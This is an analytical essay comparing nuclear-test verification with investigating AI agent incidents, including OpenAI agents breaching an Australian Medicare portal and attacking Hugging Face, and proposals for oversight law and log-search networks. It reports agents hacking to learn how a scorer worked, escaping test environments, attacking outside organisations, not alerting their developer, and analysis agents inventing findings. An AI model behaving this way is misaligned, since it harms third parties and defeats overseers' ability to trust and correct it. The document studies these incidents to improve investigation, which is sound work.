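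Part of the disagreement was about the word "hack". A security engineer might use it for any case where an outsider makes a server run unintended instructions. To many other people, it suggests a break-in that needed skill or did damage. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee that the breach was "not super-sophisticated". Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) quotes Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, as saying that the impact was "relatively minor" and that the system had not been compromised "in any way". That last remark seems inconsistent with OpenAI's description of a server that carried out the agent's instructions, but Marles may have meant that the agent had not reached the wider Medicare system.

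Another open question is whether the agent broke the law. Albanese asked for urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that in November a reporter asked him whether OpenAI had avoided criminal charges because it had not technically broken the law, and he did not answer directly. One recommendation the government accepted that month was to consider a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. That suggests officials saw a possible gap in the existing law, but it does not settle whether OpenAI had broken the law.

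### Evidence that others have to take on trust

When evidence is weak, people tend to end up near the view they started with. Suppose the seismic signal from Lop Nur is four times as likely if China tested a bomb as if it did not. Someone who initially put the chance of a test at 50 percent should raise it to 80 percent, while someone who started at 5 percent should raise it only to about 17 percent. Both reasoned correctly from the same data, but they still disagree about whether a test probably happened.

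Secret evidence might narrow the disagreement, but only if the people who disagree trust those who describe it. Yeaw declined to tell Brumfiel whether the United States had any intelligence beyond the seismic readings. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment takes the accusation seriously, partly because it may be based on secret analysis. SWP notes that governments have good reasons to protect their sources. But a government can refuse to answer whether it has strong secret evidence or none, so outsiders learn little from a refusal.

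China's refusal to explain is also weak evidence, because it might well have stayed silent whether or not it had tested a bomb. It has long been secretive about its nuclear programme, and while Joe Biden was president it turned down an invitation to visit the American test site. SWP nevertheless thinks the lack of a convincing Chinese reply strengthens the American case.

People also doubt accusations because of the accusers' motives. In October 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned this announcement just before he accused China. SWP points out that a Chinese test could give the United States a legal justification for testing again. This is a reason to ask for more evidence, but an accusation can benefit the accuser and still be true. China also had a possible motive for testing,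 because it is expanding its arsenal quickly and has data from only 45 known tests, compared with more than a thousand for the United States.

In the Australian case, the government and OpenAI each had reasons to describe the incident in a particular way. The government was preparing laws on AI, and a reporter at the press conference asked whether the incident helped Albanese's case for them. The government also had reason to emphasise what the agent had done, since an insecure portal would have embarrassed it. OpenAI had an interest in making the breach look simple and unintended. These interests don't make either account false, and the two accounts largely agree on the main facts.

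OpenAI also controlled when others learned of the incident. It had documented the breach internally by 12 August but did not tell Services Australia until 10 September, when it wrote to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email. OpenAI confirmed the German wiki incident only after Reuters had reported it (Fortune, 2026). The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), found the timing and method of disclosure in the Medicare case inadequate. It also accepted that developers know more than anyone else about what their models do, so the government will keep depending on them for information.

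None of these disputes had a judge whom both sides had accepted in advance. The White House picked the Vela panel, although the president had a stake in the answer. The CTBTO can publish what its stations recorded, but under the treaty the member states make the final judgment. Floyd noted that the procedures for investigating smaller explosions cannot be used until the treaty enters into force. In Australia, the government was the victim, and one of its own departments led the review. A court could give a binding ruling on whether OpenAI broke Australian law, but only if someone brought a case. No court has similar power to decide what happened at Lop Nur.

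## Who should investigate, and with what access?

### How test monitoring became an institution

In the summer of 1958, scientists from eight countries, four from each side of the Cold War, met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could police a ban on nuclear tests. After seven weeks, the Conference of Experts agreed on a system in which an international organisation would run about 170 control posts on land and ten on ships. Some of the posts would be on American and Soviet territory, and the organisation would send inspectors to the sites of events that the posts could not identify. The experts thought this would catch most underground explosions down to about 5 kilotons.

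The agreement lasted less than five months. In January 1959, American negotiators presented measurements showing that new underground tests in Nevada had produced weaker signals than the experts had assumed. This meant that many more earthquakes would look like a 5-kiloton bomb, and inspectors would have to visit more sites. The Soviet side refused to reopen the technical findings. By early 1963, the two governments were haggling over how many inspections to allow each year. Moscow offered two or three, and Washington asked for seven. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, signed that August, left out underground tests, so the two sides didn't have to settle the number.

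A more modest attempt followed in 1976, when the disarmament conference in Geneva, at Sweden's suggestion, set up the Group of Scientific Experts to design a worldwide exchange of seismic data. Under its mandate, the group could not judge whether such an exchange would be good enough to verify a test ban, so it could keep working through years when governments were not negotiating one.

The group ran three large trials. In 1984, stations mainly exchanged measurements, such as the arrival times and strengths of waves, over the weather services' telecommunications network. In 1991, they exchanged full recordings. The third trial began in 1995 and added a central data centre in Virginia, which located the Kara Sea tremor in 1997. When diplomats finished the CTBT in 1996, they could build on a network that was already running.

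Under the treaty, the CTBTO collects data, analyses them by agreed methods and sends the raw data and the results to every member state. The members decide what an event was. A small country with a few seismologists can therefore check an accusation made by a large one. The arrangement also protects the CTBTO, which might otherwise have to accuse its own members. The drawback is that no international official can declare that a particular state tested a bomb.

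Some doubtful cases would need an inspection on the ground. A member state can first ask the suspected state for an explanation, which is due within 48 hours. It can then request an inspection, based on data from the CTBTO's stations, its own technical intelligence or both. The Executive Council, which would have 51 member states, has 96 hours to decide, and at least 30 must vote in favour. The 30-vote threshold was a compromise between China, which wanted to require a two-thirds majority, and the United States, which wanted inspections to go ahead unless the council voted to stop them.

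Up to 40 inspectors could then search the area for as long as 130 days, including extensions. The host could close off sensitive places but would have to make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' questions in other ways. If the council found an inspection request frivolous or abusive, it could make the requesting state pay for the preparations.

The CTBTO cannot carry out such an inspection yet. The treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine have not, including the United States and China. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) described the treaty as not on track to enter into force. For now, inspectors can visit Lop Nur only if China invites them.

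### The METR and Redwood inquiry

In July 2026, OpenAI invited outsiders to examine the attack on Hugging Face, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms and results. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, was working under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Their 91-page report was published the same day as OpenAI's 37-page account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

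OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they worked together, whether they hid their actions, and whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour. The investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage or the quality of the company's own investigation, so the inquiry could not establish whether OpenAI had been careless. It also excluded the later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure, whose discovery had led the company to its link with Hugging Face, and the question of how the behaviour had arisen in training.

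Within those limits, the access was good. OpenAI provided about 1,300 transcripts containing the models' unedited reasoning, and a copy of the agents' main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. Nine of its researchers answered questions at some length. But the investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not question the research model that had done most of the attacking because OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model.

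The repeat visits made a large difference. At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators then drew 100 messages at random, looked for the agent that had written each one, and estimated that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95 percent of the board's activity. Because parts of many transcripts were missing, the collection captured only a little over 90 percent of that activity. Other investigators could use the same check to test whether a company has handed over everything relevant, although in this case OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts.

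Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and that about 95 percent of the attackers ran on the research model. According to the transcripts, the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to their test. They wrongly believed that a scorer would check how they had obtained the answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. Hugging Face, which could see what the agents had taken but not their reasoning, thought they were trying to steal the answers. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of motive, but here it matched what the agents were telling one another on the board.

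Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that only a handful of the 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), far too long for three people to read. The investigators delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 percent of the attackers. These agents overlooked a large amount of data while preparing one chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. One described an attacker's plainly malicious act without making clear that it was malicious. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying but were not confident they would have noticed if it had. Running an open-weight model, like the one Hugging Face had used, on OpenAI's machines would at least have avoided having a model review its own conduct,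 without requiring OpenAI to show its transcripts to a competitor.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the models' reasoning, while the investigators' private version had more than 100. The investigators say that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions. They stand by their findings, but an investigator who depends on companies' invitations will always face this pressure.

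### Insiders, volunteers and governments

OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. A paid adviser may work carefully, but it answers to the client, and outsiders see only what the client publishes.

METR wants independent investigators to have more access than it got at OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which leading developers' agents misbehaved, such as by escaping from a test or fabricating results. METR proposes that companies track such incidents and that independent researchers lead or review the investigations of the worst ones, with the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

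Some evaluators now work inside AI companies before any incident occurs. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations that let it redact confidential information and request delays in publication. An evaluator already inside a company can ask for logs on the first day, whereas METR and OpenAI agreed on the terms of the Hugging Face inquiry only 16 days after the last attack. But companies grant this access voluntarily, and an operator who runs a model privately has no such evaluator.

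The volunteers who found the German wiki and the urlquery attacks needed no permission and chose their own questions, but they could not make OpenAI answer those questions or preserve its logs. Governments can compel answers, but usually only from companies under their jurisdiction and for purposes set by law.

### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the two main laws on AI incidents are the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53. The AI Act applies to companies that offer AI systems or general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and delayed several of its requirements.

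| Requirement | Who must comply | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents to the AI Office (EU) | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Since August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Give the Commission access to a model for evaluation (EU) | Developers of general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2026, with detailed rules since 10 August |
| Keep automatic logs for at least six months (EU) | Providers and professional users of high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products |
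| Report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days (California) | Developers of frontier models | Since 1 January 2026 |

The logging rule would help investigators most, because it would keep evidence for months instead of weeks. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendments moved the start date for many high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. Even then, the rule would not cover most of the agents described so far. "High-risk" refers to certain regulated products and to listed uses, such as hiring, education and critical infrastructure, so an agent that tracks the price of bicycle parts would not qualify.

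Developers of the most capable models must already document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. A voluntary code of practice sets firmer deadlines, such as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

The European Commission can also examine a model. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can request the source code, the weights and access to the computers that host the model. This access can include everything the developer's own employees have, and more. The Commission can require the developer to switch off any logging that would reveal what the examiners are doing. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, these rules took effect on 10 August 2026.

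The Commission can appoint outside experts but must consider whether they have had a contract with any AI developer in the previous 12 months. This helps protect independence, but it could count against the embedded evaluators, who know the companies' systems best. The Commission could also test how a model behaves now, but it would still need the old logs to learn what one session did in July.

The July amendments come closer to what investigators need. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the AI Office supervises most AI systems built by the same company as the model inside them, which would generally include products such as Claude Code. The office can order a company to keep data, enter its premises, copy records and question staff. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate.

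These powers have two limits that matter for tracing an agent. First, the office can enter only premises within the EU, while most of the evidence about OpenAI's agents was probably in the United States. It can still demand information from a company abroad, but has to rely on what the company sends. Second, it can use what it collects only to enforce the AI Act, so it could not simply give a log to a victim who wanted to sue.

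### The first European cases

So far, the Commission has used its powers only to make requests. Its October requests concerned the attack on Hugging Face and a separate incident in which Anthropic's Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

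On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A company that broke the rules could be fined up to 3 percent of its yearly sales.

It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents, a question that Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised in October. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that this exemption includes tests inside a company. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The lawyers' argument is strongest for the unreleased model that led the attack on Hugging Face, and looks weaker for GPT-5.6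 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public. If the lawyers are right, the Act would not cover the stage at which some of the year's most serious known incidents happened.

### California's narrower rule

California's SB 53, as enacted in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as a death or injury after someone steals a model's weights or a developer loses control of a model. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

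Nobody died or was injured in the attack on Hugging Face, so only the fourth kind could apply. OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking ability that was not designed to provoke deception. The developer is the first to judge whether the agents' behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Reports under SB 53 and the AI Act go to an authority, and neither law requires the developer to tell the victim. OpenAI knew about the breach of the Medicare portal for at least four weeks before it informed Services Australia, and neither law would have required it to do so sooner. A rule requiring developers to notify victims promptly would probably help attribution more than another report to a regulator, because the victim holds evidence the developer lacks and may be about to delete it.

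### Proposals for better investigations

Ezell and colleagues base their approach to investigating agent incidents on aviation, where investigators look for causes at several levels, from a pilot's mistake to the airline's management. For agents, they suggest three groups of causes: how the developer built the system, the circumstances in which it ran, and errors in how it understood or carried out the task. To test for these causes, investigators would need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools.

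One proposal separates what a company should put in an incident report from what it should keep for investigators who ask. This is a sensible way to protect privacy. A company might report that a web page had misled an agent, but keep the page and the user's messages in case an investigator needed them. Public incident databases rarely contain such material because contributions are voluntary. The proposal still depends on investigators having the authority to request it.

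Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, consider when one country should involve others. They propose eight checks, which investigators would apply roughly in this order:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Is it within scope, which excludes military use, for example?
3. Does it involve stolen model weights, help with weapons of mass destruction or a developer's loss of control? If so, escalate at once.
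4. Is it part of a pattern of related incidents?
5. How severe is the harm on a five-level scale?
6. Do countries need to cooperate to contain it?
7. Does it cause irreversible harm beyond one country?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a risk that others share?

Under the third check, other governments would have learned of the Hugging Face incident as soon as OpenAI realised what its agents had done. Gomez and Machado criticise frameworks such as the AI Act and SB 53 for rules that apply only once harm is confirmed, because the developer who first notices a stolen model may never see the damage.

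Their first check can be hard to apply. Hugging Face knew in mid-July that an agent had attacked it, but many victims would not know. An international alert might have to begin with "possibly an AI agent", as a seismic analyst begins with an unidentified event.

*Stateless Attribution*, a 2017 RAND Corporation study, proposed a standing organisation to investigate major cyberattacks. Its members would be technical and policy experts from companies, universities and other non-governmental groups. Governments would have no formal role, because countries tend to distrust accusations from rivals. The organisation would publish its evidence and methods along with its conclusions so that other experts could check them.

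RAND's proposal is nearly the opposite of the CTBTO, which belongs to governments and does not name culprits. It would have suited the Vela case, where the White House chose who judged the evidence. But when the attacker is an AI agent, the companies that RAND wanted as members are sometimes suspects. An organisation that included OpenAI and Anthropic would need to exclude each from cases involving its own models, and probably its competitors' models too. RAND's proposed organisation also would have had no power to demand logs. No such body exists, and governments with good secret evidence have had little reason to let one make accusations for them.

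Baker draws lessons from the history of nuclear verification for possible treaties on AI. The strongest systems for checking civilian nuclear programmes, missile treaties and test bans have had no known major failures, although a violation that nobody detected would not appear in that record. Each of these systems followed a weaker one, so Baker recommends building an incomplete system early, with powers that governments can extend quickly when they want to.

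The failures of the weaker systems may be more relevant to agents. Inspectors of civilian nuclear programmes used to concentrate on facilities that states had declared, and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb while under inspection. Searching vendors' logs similarly misses agents that run privately rather than through a company's service. Nuclear inspectors now also rely on tips from national intelligence agencies to find undeclared sites. Baker writes about verifying rules for training large models, which requires thousands of specialised chips, but a small model can run on one, so such tips would not expose most private operators.

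### Could agents have their own monitoring network?

The main AI vendors could agree to search their logs at the request of victims or one another. A victim would send a unique string to a central office, which would pass it to every vendor. Each vendor would disclose only whether it had found a match.

Trade secrets would be a modest problem at this stage, because a yes-or-no answer reveals very little about a model. They would matter more once investigators wanted to read the session, but governments have accepted greater risks. Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. CTBT inspection rules, which let the host shield sensitive places, and the Commission's rules on business secrets are both examples of how to limit what investigators see.

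Privacy is a more difficult problem. Tests by Chocron and colleagues suggest that a search for semantic canaries would flag thousands of innocent sessions, so the network should accept only exact strings that a victim's server sent to the suspected agent. It would also need to check that each request came from a real incident. Otherwise, a government could submit a sentence from a banned pamphlet and learn who asked a chatbot about it. A court could approve each request to identify an account, and the office could publish how many requests each government made.

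Cost does not look like a serious obstacle for large incidents. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. Spending that much on each of METR's 44 incidents would total $17.6 million, plus salaries, and most of the incidents would be much simpler to investigate. By comparison, the CTBTO spends roughly $130 million a year. Storing every session for longer would cost more, but vendors could limit this to sessions that someone had asked about.

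The hardest problem is that each vendor holds the only copy of its logs. It can delete them, decline to search them or falsely say that it found nothing. Seismic waves from Soviet nuclear tests reached Norway without Soviet cooperation, and several countries recorded them independently. A state that refused to join a seismic network would make its tests somewhat harder to detect, but a vendor that refused to join a network for searching logs would remove its customers from the search altogether. Operators who wanted to hide would have a reason to choose that vendor.

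Agents do leave some traces outside the developer's systems. They send requests to websites, public archives and services such as urlquery, whose owners can keep records of them without asking the developer. Decoy servers like those of Pasquini and colleagues could act as monitoring stations, recording how agents behave when they attack. A network that collected these records would find signs of agents from vendors that had refused to join, and perhaps of privately run ones. It would seldom identify the operator, but it could show that several victims were dealing with the same agent, and it would make a false denial riskier for a vendor.

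The Group of Scientific Experts began by exchanging seismic arrival times and left full recordings for later. Vendors could likewise start with a limited trial that involved no real customers. Each would run test agents on its competitors' services, have them read pages containing known codes, and ask the competitors to find those sessions after a week and again after a month. The results would show how many sessions each vendor could find, how long the search took and how many had already disappeared.
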